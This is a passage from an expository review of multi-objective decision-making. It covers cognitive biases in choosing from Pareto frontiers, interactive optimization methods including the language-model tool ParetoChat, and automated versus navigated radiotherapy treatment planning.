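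The apartment experiment by Sun and colleagues showed that choosing weights in advance does not avoid anchoring. To see whether the choice of reference attribute affected decisions, they generated 100 sets of five non-dominated apartments and ranked each set with both versions of every participant's weights. On average, the two rankings ordered 15 percent of the pairs differently. The simulation had no comparison in which people answered the same questions twice, so some of this difference may be ordinary inconsistency in their answers. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025), an earlier experiment with 320 people, found a similar problem when analysts ask how much people value different levels of a single attribute. The analyst's starting point affected the answers, and the bias shrank when the analyst offered an opposite starting point or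 none.

### Whether long lists put people off

Too many options can make people less likely to choose any of them, an effect psychologists call choice overload. The best-known evidence comes from a grocery store, where Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table with either six or 24 exotic jams. Of the shoppers who stopped at the smaller display, 30 percent went on to buy a jam, compared with 3 percent at the larger one.

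Later experiments often failed to find that people do worse with more options. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants in total. The average difference between small and large sets was 0.02 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where positive numbers mean that people did worse with more options. One failed replication repeated the jam study in a German supermarket.

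In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analyzed 99 observations and found a significant overall effect of assortment size on choice overload after accounting for four conditions. Overload is more likely when the task is difficult, the set of options is complex, people are uncertain about their own preferences, or they want to minimize effort.

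The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that results varied widely between experiments, and that people with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options. If large sets help some people and hurt others, the effects could average out to near zero. More recent evidence from real customers is also mixed. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments*, a study of a food delivery platform, found that a wider selection attracted new customers but reduced how often people ordered.

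A Pareto frontier meets several of the conditions for overload. The options are complex, and people turn to a frontier because they are unsure of their preferences. Scheibehenne and colleagues also note that overload presumably requires many non-dominated options, since a clear winner makes it easy to choose from any list. Every option on a frontier is non-dominated. On the other hand, officials usually know their field, and they can't leave without choosing, as a shopper can.

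We can't tell from either analysis how long a short list should be. The large sets in the 50 experiments had 34 options on average, far fewer than the thousands on some of the Amazon frontiers. The experimenters also mostly measured whether people chose anything and how satisfied they were, but a council could be satisfied with a plan from a list that omitted a better one.

### Preferences that people form while choosing

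One explanation for these effects is that people often don't know in advance how many pounds a saved minute is worth to them, for example, and work it out as they choose. *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024) draws on field research with decision-makers and defines the task as one in which people form their preferences step by step while choosing.

This can be an argument against leaving the weighing to people. If they form their weights while looking at a list, whoever designs the list helps to set the weights. A council that sees A, B and D might choose B and conclude that a minute is not worth £100 million. If it had seen B, D and E instead, it might have chosen D and concluded that a minute is worth that much. Either way, the council would regard the decision as its own. If an engineer fixes the weights in advance, other people at least have a number they can dispute.

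But people may also need to see what is possible before they know what they want. Most of the Colorado water managers changed their picks after seeing two more objectives. They may have learned something that mattered to them, or they may just have been reacting to two new columns on a screen. We can't tell which from their choices alone.

If people are learning, the influence of decoys and starting points should fade with experience, and people should make the same choice when they see the options arranged differently. *Field Experiments on Anchoring of Economic Valuations* provides some evidence that the influence fades. It found that anchors influenced inexperienced consumers but had little effect on experienced ones, and that the anchors' effects on market prices soon disappeared. But experience doesn't reliably prevent anchoring. Sun and colleagues cite research in which a roll of the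 dice influenced the sentences that legal professionals chose.

Each view is probably right about some choices. A council that values a minute at £300 million will prefer D to B however the software draws them. One that values it at about £100 million is nearly indifferent, so the display may determine which it picks. Such a council loses little by its own standards either way, but the choice still makes a difference of eight minutes to passengers and £800 million to taxpayers.

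A council can easily check for this by looking at the same plans again in a different order, starting with a different plan, and seeing whether it makes the same choice. If it doesn't, it values the plans about equally and should look for other reasons to prefer one.

### Tradeoffs people would rather not make openly

Suppose there are two versions of D, and one costs £60 million more because it includes platform barriers that should prevent three deaths. If the council picks the cheaper version, anyone can work out that it declined to pay £20 million to prevent a death.

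The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo tradeoff" for an exchange of something people treat as sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a large sum to save a sick child. Readers condemned an administrator who kept the money. They also thought less of one who saved the child after long deliberation than of one who did so immediately. When the administrator had to choose between saving one child and saving another, long deliberation improved readers' opinion of the administrator.

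These reactions suggest why an official might not want to be seen studying a chart of deaths against cost. The participants were judging a fictional official, though, so their reactions don't show how real officials behave. According to Tetlock, people avoid such choices by delaying, passing the decision to someone else, or describing it in vague terms. They may also present it as a choice between lives, for example by arguing that the money for the barriers could pay for ambulances.

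Another approach is to formulate the problem with the sacred objective as a constraint, such as a limit on deaths. The limit still implies a price, the cost of preventing one more death, but the list of options no longer shows it. This may make a decision easier to reach, but it hides the tradeoff from the people who have to live with it.

People who choose after seeing the options don't have to write down the price of a life in advance, but others can still calculate it from the finished list. Some officials may therefore prefer a single score, because it hides the tradeoff.

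### From shoppers to officials

Very little of this evidence comes from experts choosing from a real frontier. The two attraction experiments on scatter plots used online workers, and many of the overload experiments involved chocolates, jam and other consumer goods. Sun and colleagues asked people recruited online about hypothetical apartments. In *Exploring visualization support for early-career decision making*, Oral, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues studied higher-stakes choices, but their participants were also beginners, including students taking out their first loan. The nine Colorado managers were professionals, but they were choosing for an imaginary utility. Physicians who choose among radiotherapy plans, discussed in a later section, come closer to being experts choosing from a real frontier.

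Experts aren't necessarily less prone to these effects. Familiarity with the subject and strong prior preferences weaken the attraction effect, but researchers have linked having to justify a choice with a stronger effect, and a council has to justify its choices in public. The lottery tickets were designed to be close in value, each worth about $10 on average, so the size of the shift probably doesn't carry over to decisions in which one option is clearly better for the people choosing.

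Research that Dimara, Bailly and colleagues review suggests that combining independent judgments can cancel out individual errors, but that people who form their judgments during a discussion can amplify one another's errors. A council could therefore have its members look at the plans separately, perhaps in different orders, and write down their picks before they meet.

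## Letting people steer the search

Even council members who study the plans separately choose from a list the computer has already finished. Interactive methods replace that single choice with a loop in which the computer shows one or a few options, people react, and the computer uses their reactions to find the next. Miettinen and Hakanen (2017), in *Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?*, argue that this spares people disappointment and saves computing time. People who state their preferences before the search may hope for too much or too little and find out only when they see the result. A computer that works out the whole frontier may spend much of its time on options nobody would consider.

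Steering the search saves more work as the number of objectives grows. Someone who states the level they hope to reach on each of ten objectives supplies only ten numbers per round, however large the frontier is.

### Naming levels to reach

The reference-point method, which Wierzbicki proposed in 1980, works like this:

1. The decision-maker names a level they would like to reach on each objective. Together these levels form the reference point.
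2. The computer rescales the objectives and finds the non-dominated option whose largest shortfall from those levels is smallest.
3. The decision-maker looks at the result, then accepts it or changes the levels and goes back to step 2.

Step 2 uses the achievement function from the section on computing the frontier, except that exceeding a level now counts in an option's favor instead of against it. If the levels are too modest, the computer returns an option that meets or exceeds all of them, and if they are too ambitious, it returns one that comes as close as possible. People can therefore start without knowing what is achievable.

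Suppose the council in the invented example sets targets of £2.5 billion for cost, 35 minutes for the mean journey and 100 for demolished homes. The computer divides each plan's shortfall against each target by that objective's range across the six plans.

| Plan (invented) | Cost (£ billion) | Minutes | Homes | Largest shortfall, round 1 | Largest shortfall, round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
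| A | 2.0 | 48 | 120 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B | 2.6 | 41 | 300 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| C | 3.1 | 40 | 40 | **0.29** | 0.29 |
| D | 3.4 | 33 | 350 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| E | 4.5 | 31 | 500 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F | 3.6 | 37 | 20 | 0.44 | **0.12** |

In round 1 the computer shows plan C. The council finds its 40-minute journey too slow, so it raises the hoped-for cost to £3.5 billion, and in round 2 the computer shows F. The council then changes the hoped-for journey time to 33 minutes and gets F again. Plan D takes 33 minutes, but it appears only if the council also raises the hoped-for level for demolished homes to about 240. After a few rounds the council has learned that a faster journey than F's would mean demolishing many more homes, and it has looked closely at only two or three plans.

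Levels also have a more direct effect than weights. Miettinen and Hakanen cite an example in which someone weights five criteria to choose among three possible spouses, and the candidate with the best weighted sum is the worst on the criterion with the largest weight.

### Improve, keep or relax

With NIMBUS, people react to the current option instead of naming a target from scratch. They put each objective into one of five classes: improve it, improve it up to a stated level, keep it as it is, let it get worse down to a stated limit, or let it change freely. They have to ask for improvement in at least one objective and allow at least one other to get worse, because no other option on the frontier is better on everything.

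If the council is looking at plan C, it might ask for a shorter journey and allow the cost to rise to up to £3.7 billion and demolitions to up to 100 homes. Only F meets those conditions. If the council removes the limit on demolitions, the computer returns D, which is faster still.

The same classification can lead to different options depending on the formula that turns it into a search. *Synchronous approach in interactive multiobjective optimization* (2006) therefore proposes using several formulas at once, and current software shows up to four options per round. People can thus choose between formulas without needing to know the formulas exist.

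### Starting from a poor point

Both of these methods move from one frontier option to another, so every step makes something worse. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and, as the anchoring experiments in the previous section showed, to stay near their starting point. Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues (2010) responded with the *NAUTILUS method*, which starts from a point nobody would want to keep and improves every objective at every step.

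The usual starting point combines the worst value that each objective takes on the frontier. For the transit plans, that is £4.5 billion, 48 minutes and 500 homes. People say how many steps they want to take and which improvements matter most. The computer finds a frontier option in that direction and moves part of the way towards it. Miettinen and Ruiz (2016), in *NAUTILUS Framework*, write the step as

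$$z^h = \frac{n_h - 1}{n_h}\, z^{h-1} + \frac{1}{n_h}\, f^h,$$

where $z^{h-1}$ is the current point, $f^h$ is the list of objective values of the option ahead, and $n_h$ is the number of steps left, including this one. On the last step $n_h = 1$, so the search lands on the frontier.

Suppose the council wants to take three steps and improve all three objectives evenly. In the first step, the computer moves a third of the way toward plan C, reaching £4.03 billion, 45.3 minutes and 347 homes. No plan has exactly these values, but at least one real plan is as good or better on all three objectives.

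Each step also rules out options, because the method never lets an objective get worse. A is now too slow, E is too expensive, and D demolishes three homes too many. The fastest journey still available to the council has risen from 31 minutes to 37. Miettinen and Ruiz recommend showing people these shrinking ranges and letting them go back a step. With four steps instead of three, the first step would have been smaller and D would still be available. The tradeoffs therefore remain, and someone who ignores the ranges can lose a good plan even while every objective improves.

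In a variant called E-NAUTILUS, people pick the next point from several that the computer proposes. The computer groups the frontier options that are still within reach and offers a point partway towards the middle of each group. Choosing a point takes less thought than stating a direction, but the method saves less computing because the computer needs a representative set of frontier options before the session starts.

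### What 164 students reported

*An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties* (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods in a study of 164 economics and business students in Málaga, whose average age was 19. Each student used one method to balance economic, social and environmental objectives in a sustainability problem. 64 students used E-NAUTILUS, 56 used the reference-point method and 44 used NIMBUS. A session took about 45 minutes. The students answered some questions after the first and fourth rounds and the rest at the end, mostly on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

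| Statement (paraphrased) | E-NAUTILUS | Reference point | NIMBUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I felt tired | 2.95 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| Reaching an acceptable solution took too many rounds | 3.21 | 4.23 | 4.37 |
| I had to work hard | 3.84 | 4.60 | 4.27 |
| The method was easy to learn | 5.87 | 5.13 | 5.37 |
| The first results reflected my preferences | 4.97 | 4.05 | 5.34 |
| I know more about the problem after the first round | 5.23 | 4.91 | 5.41 |
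| I am satisfied with the solution I chose | 5.14 | 4.81 | 5.68 |
| The solution I found is the best one | 4.33 | 4.28 | 5.05 |

The differences between methods are statistically significant on every line except the one about knowing more. All three groups correctly rated the conflict between the economy and the environment as the strongest. E-NAUTILUS was the least tiring even though its users took the longest, about 16 minutes versus 14 for the other two. NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their final choice, but 43 percent of them restarted at least once, compared with 9 percent of E-NAUTILUS users. Afsar and colleagues suggest exploring with a method like E-NAUTILUS and then fine-tuning with one like NIMBUS.

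The reference-point method did worst on most of these measures, although it has the simplest input. When asked why they had stopped, 16 of its 56 users said that they couldn't reach a satisfactory compromise or couldn't get the method to work, compared with four of the 44 NIMBUS users. The same team had earlier given both methods to 16 people, mostly students and researchers. Nine found the reference-point method easier to use, but 13 would rather use NIMBUS again.

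Afsar and colleagues measured how people felt about their choices and left an analysis of the chosen solutions to future work. NIMBUS users might have found better options, or they might have become confident after making small adjustments around a mediocre one. The experiment also had no group that picked from a finished list or set weights, so it can't show that steering works better than either. It used only three objectives, few enough for a short list to work well, so it didn't test steering where it should help most.

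### Requests in ordinary language

All these methods require managers to give numbers or classes, but managers may prefer just to say that an option is too expensive. ParetoChat, which Ceyhan described in October 2026, puts a language model between the manager and the optimization software. The model reads the request, looks up earlier options in the session, and chooses one of the scalarization formulas that the software supports, along with its parameters. An ordinary solver then finds the option. The model presents the result, explains which formula it used, and asks for feedback, which it uses in later rounds.

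Ceyhan gives an example with 14 delivery options that differ in cost and time. The user first asked for a balance between the two. ParetoChat gave each objective a weight of 0.5, and the solver returned an option costing €9,000 and taking 36 minutes. The user then wanted a time of around 30 minutes. ParetoChat used 30 as a reference level, and the result was an option costing €25,000 and taking 34 minutes. The user thought this cost too much and asked for something in between. ParetoChat limited the search to costs and times between those of the first two options, and the result was an option costing €14,000 and taking 35 minutes.

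The second answer is a little worrying because the user could easily have concluded from it that 30 minutes was impossible. According to the on-screen explanation, the search had looked for a time as close as possible to 30 minutes, but one of the 14 options took exactly 30 minutes and cost €100,000. Ceyhan attributes the suggestion of 34 minutes to the user's earlier interest in balanced solutions. It was probably the more useful suggestion, since few people would pay €75,000 more to save four minutes.

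### A test with simulated users

Ceyhan tested ParetoChat against the reference-point method and NIMBUS, using a second language-model agent instead of people as the decision-maker. A hidden formula gave each option a value, which the agent could learn only after a method had shown it that option. The agent had up to 15 requests to find the option with the highest value.

The test problems were knapsack problems, which involve choosing items under a weight limit when each item contributes to several objectives, and set-partitioning problems, which resemble assigning each order to exactly one courier. Ceyhan measured the quality of the final choice $\hat z$ as

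$$g = \frac{V^* - V(\hat z)}{V^* - V_{\min}},$$

where $V^*$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest hidden values on the frontier. A gap of 0 means that the agent found its best option, and a gap of 100 percent means that it ended with its worst. The table gives the results when the hidden value was a weighted sum, with 30 runs for each method on each problem.

| Problem | Method | Options viewed (mean) | Runs that found the best option | Mean gap |
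| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | NIMBUS | 14.0 | 22 | 0.96% |
| | Reference point | 13.3 | 7 | 2.82% |
| | ParetoChat | 5.3 | 15 | 0.84% |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | NIMBUS | 17.8 | 0 | 6.36% |
| | Reference point | 18.1 | 7 | 1.60% |
| | ParetoChat | 6.1 | 1 | 4.15% |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | NIMBUS | 14.8 | 3 | 6.18% |
| | Reference point | 19.5 | 14 | 1.58% |
| | ParetoChat | 5.6 | 5 | 6.46% |
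| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | NIMBUS | 10.5 | 17 | 0.25% |
| | Reference point | 9.5 | 19 | 0.35% |
| | ParetoChat | 5.6 | 20 | 0.43% |

The agent looked at far fewer options with ParetoChat than with the other methods, mainly because ParetoChat returns one option per request and the others can return several. With two objectives, this made the results little or no worse, but with three or four, the reference-point method found clearly better options.

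The test may also have favored ParetoChat because the hidden formula was a weighted sum, and ParetoChat often turns requests into weighted sums itself. When the hidden formula instead penalized large shortfalls more heavily than small ones, ParetoChat had the largest mean gap on all four problems. With three objectives, its mean gap was 3.29 percent, compared with 0.71 percent for the reference-point method and 1.53 percent for NIMBUS.

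More rounds improved the results. When Ceyhan instructed the agent to make at least 15 requests, it found the best option in nine of the 30 three-objective runs instead of one, and the gap fell to 1.7 percent. This is about as good as the reference-point method, and the agent looked at 11 options instead of 18. But ParetoChat took about 11 minutes of running time per session, and Ceyhan doubts that people would go through so many rounds.

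Simulated users make the comparison repeatable, but they differ from managers in ways that probably matter. The simulated user received an exact score for every option it saw, and the formula behind the score never changed. A manager has no such score and may realize halfway through that something else matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran both sides of the conversation, so the simulated user's requests may have been easier for ParetoChat to interpret than a manager's. The benchmark shows that the translation can work when the user can recognize a good option, but it doesn't show whether people would end up with better choices.

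### Minimizing, but not quite

Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past data from Just Eat Takeaway. One case had 449 orders, 284 couriers, and three objectives, each measured in total minutes: pickup delays, delivery delays, and the couriers' travel time to the pickup points.

| Request (paraphrased) | Weight or priority that ParetoChat gave delivery delay | Pickup delay | Delivery delay | Travel to pickup |
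| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimize delivery delay | Weight 0.8 | 4 | 288 | 633 |
| Go further: what is the minimum? | Weight 0.8 | 4 | 288 | 633 |
| The same request again | Weight 0.9 | 4 | 285 | 668 |
| Minimize it with the lexicographic method | First priority | 10 | 285 | 668 |

A lexicographic method minimizes the most important objective first and considers the others only to break ties. The user wanted this from the start, or at least from the second request, but ParetoChat kept giving some weight to the other two objectives until the user named the method. The final result also had six more minutes of pickup delay than the one before and no improvement elsewhere, because the company's solver isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. In the other courier case, a nearly identical request to minimize delivery delay had led to a lexicographic search immediately.

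The mistake made a difference of only three minutes across 449 orders, but a user who trusted the first answer could not have known it was so small. Ceyhan's safeguard is to display the weights so that people can correct them. This works only for people who see that a weight of 0.8 is not the same as minimizing, and managers who know this have less need for a translator.

### Stopping early

The loop lets people change their minds, but each round takes time, and the quality of the result depends on how long they keep going. Ceyhan cites observations by Korhonen and Wallenius from 1997 that sessions often end after a few rounds, perhaps because people are satisfied, tired, or more sensitive to losses than to gains. When sessions end early, the starting point and the path can affect the choice. In the Málaga experiment, about 45 percent of NIMBUS users and 36 percent of reference-point users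 stopped before the fourth round. Most said they had found a satisfactory solution, and they may well have, but someone who has seen only part of the frontier can't tell how good the rest is.

A council can check its choice by starting again from a very different plan, as it could with a finished list, but when it steers the search, this takes a second session.

### Obeying targets or learning preferences

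Interactive methods also differ in what the computer does with people's answers. The reference-point method and NIMBUS turn each answer into targets and limits for the next search. They don't need to model why the council wants a shorter journey, and a council that changes its mind can just enter new levels.

Other methods use the answers to estimate what people want. In 1976, Zionts and Wallenius proposed asking people to compare pairs of options and working out which weights fit their answers. In the invented example with only cost and journey time, suppose the council prefers B to D. If its preferences follow a weighted sum, a minute must be worth less than £100 million to it, which rules out D and E. A second comparison, between A and B, settles the choice without the council having to name a weight.

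This is efficient as long as the assumption holds. But the council may have preferred B because it demolishes 50 fewer homes than D, in which case the computer has drawn the wrong conclusion about minutes. Or the council may have been nearly indifferent and picked the plan it saw first. In both cases the computer discards D and E on weak evidence, and since no one sees them again, no one has a reason to object. Like other methods based on weighted sums, this method can never recommend C. A careless answer can also affect every later round, whereas with a target-based method it spoils only one.

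More flexible models relax the assumption about weights. *LILO* (2025) lets people comment in their own words. As Ceyhan explains, a language model turns the comments into preferences between pairs of options, and a statistical model fitted to those pairs helps choose what to try next. Because the statistical model also estimates its own uncertainty, the search can continue to explore where the person's preferences are unclear. The experiments again relied on simulated decision-makers.

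ParetoChat is somewhere in between. It has no explicit model of the user's values, but it interprets each request in light of earlier ones, which is how a request for 30 minutes could lead to an option that took 34. This is useful when people speak loosely, but the software may act on preferences inferred from earlier requests instead of what they just asked for.

A model of the user can even replace the user. Yadav and Deb (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, trained neural networks to supply the reactions that NIMBUS and three similar methods need from a user. One network selects which objectives to improve, keep or relax, and another sets the limits, with some random variation to imitate human imprecision. Yadav and Deb built these networks to compare methods without recruiting people, and each pair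 is directed toward a preset target. The same design could run a real search if a person's past answers replaced that target. The system would then contain a model of a human, and one safety argument for presenting options is that it could avoid such models.

Under Ceyhan's plan, managers would use ParetoChat on past or artificial cases, and the company would infer their preferences from the session logs and supply them to the software that assigns orders in real time. This makes practical sense because nobody can hold a conversation about every batch of orders. Managers would still explore the tradeoffs in the practice cases, but a formula fixed in advance would again weigh them for live orders.

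## Radiotherapy planning, where both approaches are in clinical use

Hospitals that treat cancer with radiation use both of the approaches open to the delivery company in the previous section. In some, a planner or physician weighs the goals for each patient by exploring that patient's frontier. In others, experts agree once on priorities for a whole group, such as prostate patients, and software applies them to produce one plan per patient.

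### The planning task

As with the proton-therapy plans described earlier, a planner has to balance the dose to the tumor against the dose to each nearby organ, and in the head and neck there can be more than ten of these. Craft (2013), in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*, sets out the calculation. The software divides the patient's scan into about a million small cubes, and the radiation into about 10,000 narrow beams whose strengths it can set separately. If $x$ lists the strengths and $d$ the doses to the cubes, then

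$$d = Dx, \qquad x \ge 0,$$

where the matrix $D$ records how much each beam contributes to each cube. The unit of dose is the gray (Gy), and a course of treatment for prostate cancer typically adds up to between 60 and 80 Gy.

Planners can't weigh a million separate dose values, so they condense the doses to each organ into a few measures, such as the mean, the maximum, or the share of the organ that receives more than a given dose. Breedveld, Craft and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-criteria optimization and decision-making in radiotherapy*, put the number of these criteria at 10 to 30. The positions of tumors and organs vary between patients, so the achievable tradeoffs vary too, and the computer has to run a new optimization for each patient.

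Traditionally, the physician writes down their wishes and a planner adjusts weights until a plan comes close to them. If the physician isn't satisfied, the planner tries again, until they agree or run out of time. According to *Automated Radiotherapy Planning for Patient-Specific Exploration of the Trade-Off* (2020), oncologists still generally evaluated only one plan per patient.

### Moving along the frontier with sliders

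Pareto navigation lets someone explore many plans instead. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, tested it at Massachusetts General Hospital, with physicians doing the exploring themselves:

1. A planner loads a template for the type of cancer, which lists the objectives and sets loose limits on the dose.
2. The computer minimizes various weighted sums of the objectives. For $n$ objectives it produces at least $n+1$ plans, and by default up to about $4n$.
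3. The screen shows a slider for each objective. When the physician moves one, the software blends the precomputed plans to improve that objective and immediately redraws the dose.
4. Once the physician is satisfied, the software turns the blend into instructions for the treatment machine and recalculates the dose.

Blending works because averaging the beam strengths of two plans also averages their doses in every cube. Any two sets of beam strengths have another set halfway between them, which isn't true of metro lines, so a few dozen plans are enough. The physicians had nine sliders on average for prostate cancer and 15 for brain tumors, so at most about 60 plans approximated a frontier with 14 dimensions.

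Weighted sums are also safer here than for the transit plans, because the frontier has no dents if the objectives and limits are convex. Some common measures, such as the share of an organ above a given dose, aren't convex, but Craft reports that this causes little trouble in practice.

### Planning from a wish-list

In 2010, Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, introduced a different system called Erasmus-iCycle. *Automatic Configuration of Fast Automated Multi‐Objective Treatment Planning in Radiotherapy* (van Haveren, 2021) explains that it works from a "wish-list" of constraints that no plan may break and objectives in order of priority. The computer works down the list. In an example from Craft, it first maximizes the probability of controlling the tumor while keeping the dose to the spinal cord at or below 45 Gy. If the highest probability it can achieve is 98 percent, it then minimizes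 the mean dose to the lungs while keeping the same limit on the spinal cord and a probability of control of at least 97 percent.

In general, step $k$ is to

$$\text{minimize } f_k(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(d) \le f_i^* + \varepsilon_i \text{ for every } i < k,$$

where $f_i^*$ is the best value from step $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is a small allowance for making it worse. The original constraints apply at every step.

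The choice of plan depends on the allowance as well as the order. Suppose the council in the invented example caps demolitions at 400 homes and ranks journey time first and demolitions second. D is the fastest plan within the cap, at 33 minutes. With an allowance of three minutes, the council builds D because no other plan qualifies. With five minutes, F also qualifies, and the council builds it instead because it demolishes 330 fewer homes.

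A clinic therefore has to tune its wish-list. It starts with a simple guess and generates plans for five to ten former patients. Physicians, physicists and planning staff judge the plans and revise the list, repeating this until nobody can suggest an improvement. The clinic then uses the list unchanged for every new patient in the group. By November 2014, Erasmus MC was planning treatment for about 600 patients a year this way.

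The experts react to finished plans, as people do with interactive methods, but those plans were made for earlier patients. Their judgments help new patients only to the extent that those patients resemble the earlier ones.

Working down the list requires a separate optimization for each objective. Van Haveren's thesis presents a version of the reference-point method that needs only one. For 30 prostate patients, it cut the average computing time from 12.4 minutes to 1.2, with plans of similar quality. Organs shift from day to day, and a treatment can have 40 sessions. Faster planning could let clinics adapt the plan at each session, when the patient has to wait for the computer to finish.

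### Organ doses, time and physicians' preferences

*Toward fully automated multicriterial plan generation* (Voet, Dirkx and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of wish-lists in 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Treating physicians compared an Erasmus-iCycle plan with one that a dosimetrist, a specialist in designing plans, had made by hand, and decided which to use for treatment. They chose the automated plan in 32 of 33 comparisons. The automated plans lowered the mean dose to the mouth by 2.8 Gy and to the swallowing muscles, esophagus and larynx by 3.3 Gy. They also covered the target (the tumor plus a margin around it) better in 15 of the 20 patients.

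Part of this advantage may have come from the beam directions, which Erasmus-iCycle optimized and the dosimetrists chose by hand. But the dosimetrists could adjust their goals for each patient, while Erasmus-iCycle used a fixed wish-list, and this flexibility didn't make up for their weaker search.

Later blinded comparisons have shown smaller margins. In *Proof of concept of fully automated adaptive workflow*, from 2025, the automated head and neck plan was preferred in 65 percent of comparisons. But automation has continued to reduce organ doses. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, from 2026, covers three years of clinical use. In its ten validation cases, automated plans lowered the mean dose to the salivary gland nearest the tumor by 4.8 Gy and to the esophagus by 3.9 Gy.

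The evidence for physicians moving the sliders is less encouraging. Müller and colleagues asked physicians to navigate plans for 22 of their own former patients without seeing the plan each patient had received. Two weeks later, the physicians compared each navigated plan with the one the patient had received, without knowing which was which. For the prostate patients, a second physician who had not navigated any plans also compared them.

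| Who compared the plans | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician who had navigated, 12 brain tumors | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Physician who had navigated, 10 prostate cancers | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second physician, same 10 prostate cancers | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Physicians preferred their own plan in five of 22 cases and the dosimetrist's in 12. The difference isn't statistically significant, and most preferences were slight. The dosimetrists had also used navigation software for the original plans, so the experiment compared who should use the software and didn't test whether it helps. Still, the case for navigation is that the physician knows best which tradeoff is right. If so, physicians should usually prefer their own plan when they see it again two weeks later, and in this experiment they usually didn't.

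*Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025) tested whether navigation could improve on clinical plans made with software that predicts achievable organ doses from past cases. For ten patients with throat cancer, navigation lowered the mean dose to the larynx by 3.9 Gy and to two groups of swallowing muscles by 2.0 and 3.4 Gy. However, the dose was less even, and three plans fell slightly short of the goal for the region that needs the lowest dose. No oncologist reviewed the plans, so it isn't certain that physicians would have wanted this tradeoff.

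These reductions are about as large as those from the 2013 wish-list, but the comparison is rough because Howard and colleagues started from better plans. The most useful comparison of the two approaches would give a physician a navigated plan and a wish-list plan for the same patient, but none of these studies did that.

Navigation saves time compared with adjusting weights by hand. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, planners spent a median of 37 minutes of active work on each stomach cancer plan, compared with 91 using the conventional method. Müller and colleagues estimated that physician navigation would save planners up to 20 minutes on a prostate case and 55 on a brain tumor. Physicians would still spend about seven minutes on a prostate case, but about 15 minutes on a brain tumor instead of 20 to 25.

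Computing and navigating the plans took an average of 40 minutes in Howard and colleagues' study, which was still too long for their clinic to do for every patient. They suggest reserving navigation for complex cases. Faster computing may help. In *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026) aim to compute hundreds of plans while the patient waits.

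### Setting the sliders once for a whole clinic

A clinic can also use sliders to set up an automated system. *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (Wheeler, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an operator explores the tradeoffs for a former patient and stores the weights behind the chosen plan. The software then applies those weights to everyone with the same type of cancer, adjusting its targets to each patient's anatomy. The operator can see the options directly instead of tuning a wish-list by trial and error.

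Wheeler and colleagues set up the system for two hospitals and tested it on 20 prostate patients from each. At each hospital, an oncologist and a dosimetrist compared the automated and original plans without knowing which was which. They judged the automated plan better for 31 of the 40 patients. The mean dose to the rectum fell by 3.7 Gy at one hospital and 1.8 Gy at the other.

Whoever adjusts the sliders during setup is making a choice for every later patient, and the same paper shows how large the effect can be. Wheeler and colleagues chose two slider settings for a single patient, one of which spared the rectum much more but gave a less even and less closely fitting dose. The mean rectal dose for that patient differed by 7.4 Gy between the settings. When the software applied both settings to nine other patients, the average difference was 8.7 Gy, more than twice what either hospital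 gained by switching from manual to automated planning. Wheeler and colleagues picked the two settings to be far apart, so real disagreements would probably produce smaller differences.

*Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software without sliders. It computes plans along the Pareto frontier for each patient, selects the one that weights all objectives equally, and refines it automatically. This takes about ten minutes for a prostate plan. Four dosimetrists each rated ten of these plans and found them acceptable in 33 of 40 ratings. In a trial with 41 current patients, dosimetrists spent a median of ten more minutes improving each plan, often to move small areas of high dose away from an organ. Physicians then approved the results.

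The system computes part of a frontier, but nobody chooses a plan from it. The effect of equal weights depends on how the clinic wrote its list of objectives. If two of the objectives concern the rectum and one concerns the bladder, the rectum effectively counts twice.

People still intervene when software sets the priorities. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025), automatic planning took just under six minutes on average, but half of the 50 plans needed at least one more run with different priorities before they met the clinical requirements.

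### How far clinicians disagree

Fixing the weights for a whole clinic makes more sense if its clinicians want roughly the same thing. In a 2020 experiment that Howard and colleagues cite, Kyroudi and colleagues tested whether clinicians' preferences agree for prostate cancer plans. Nine radiation oncologists and ten medical physicists rated pairs of plans for five patients. Along each frontier, a lower dose to the rectum meant more underdosing of the target.

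The highest-rated plans had 1 to 4 percent underdosing. Within that range, oncologists favored 2.5 to 4 percent, which spares the rectum more, while physicists favored 1 to 2.5 percent, which covers the target better. A clinic's plans would therefore depend on whether its physicists or its oncologists wrote the wish-list.

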